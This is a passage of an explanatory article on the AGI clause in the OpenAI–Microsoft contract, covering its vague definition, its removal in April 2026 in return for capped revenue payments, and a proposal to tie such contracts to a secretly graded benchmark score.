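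The clause used the charter's definition, and the announcement included no test for the panel to apply. Lawyers could have argued about whether "most" work meant most hours, most wages or most occupations, whether physical work counted, and whether AI had to be doing the work already or only be able to do it.

When the companies removed the clause in April 2026, they agreed that the revenue payments would run through 2030, up to a cap, according to OpenAI (2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty and no longer had to worry about OpenAI triggering the clause. Brockman made his claim about Astra a little over four months later. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration to the same effect would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on the panel's decision.

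Companies that still want a contract to depend on AI's abilities should specify an event that outsiders can check. The event could be a score of at least 95 on a fixed version of the Hendrycks scale, with a named body to grade the test and an end date in case nobody runs it. The seller would then have a reason to train its models for that test, so the graders would need to keep the questions secret. OpenAI and Microsoft chose a simpler solution and used calendar dates.
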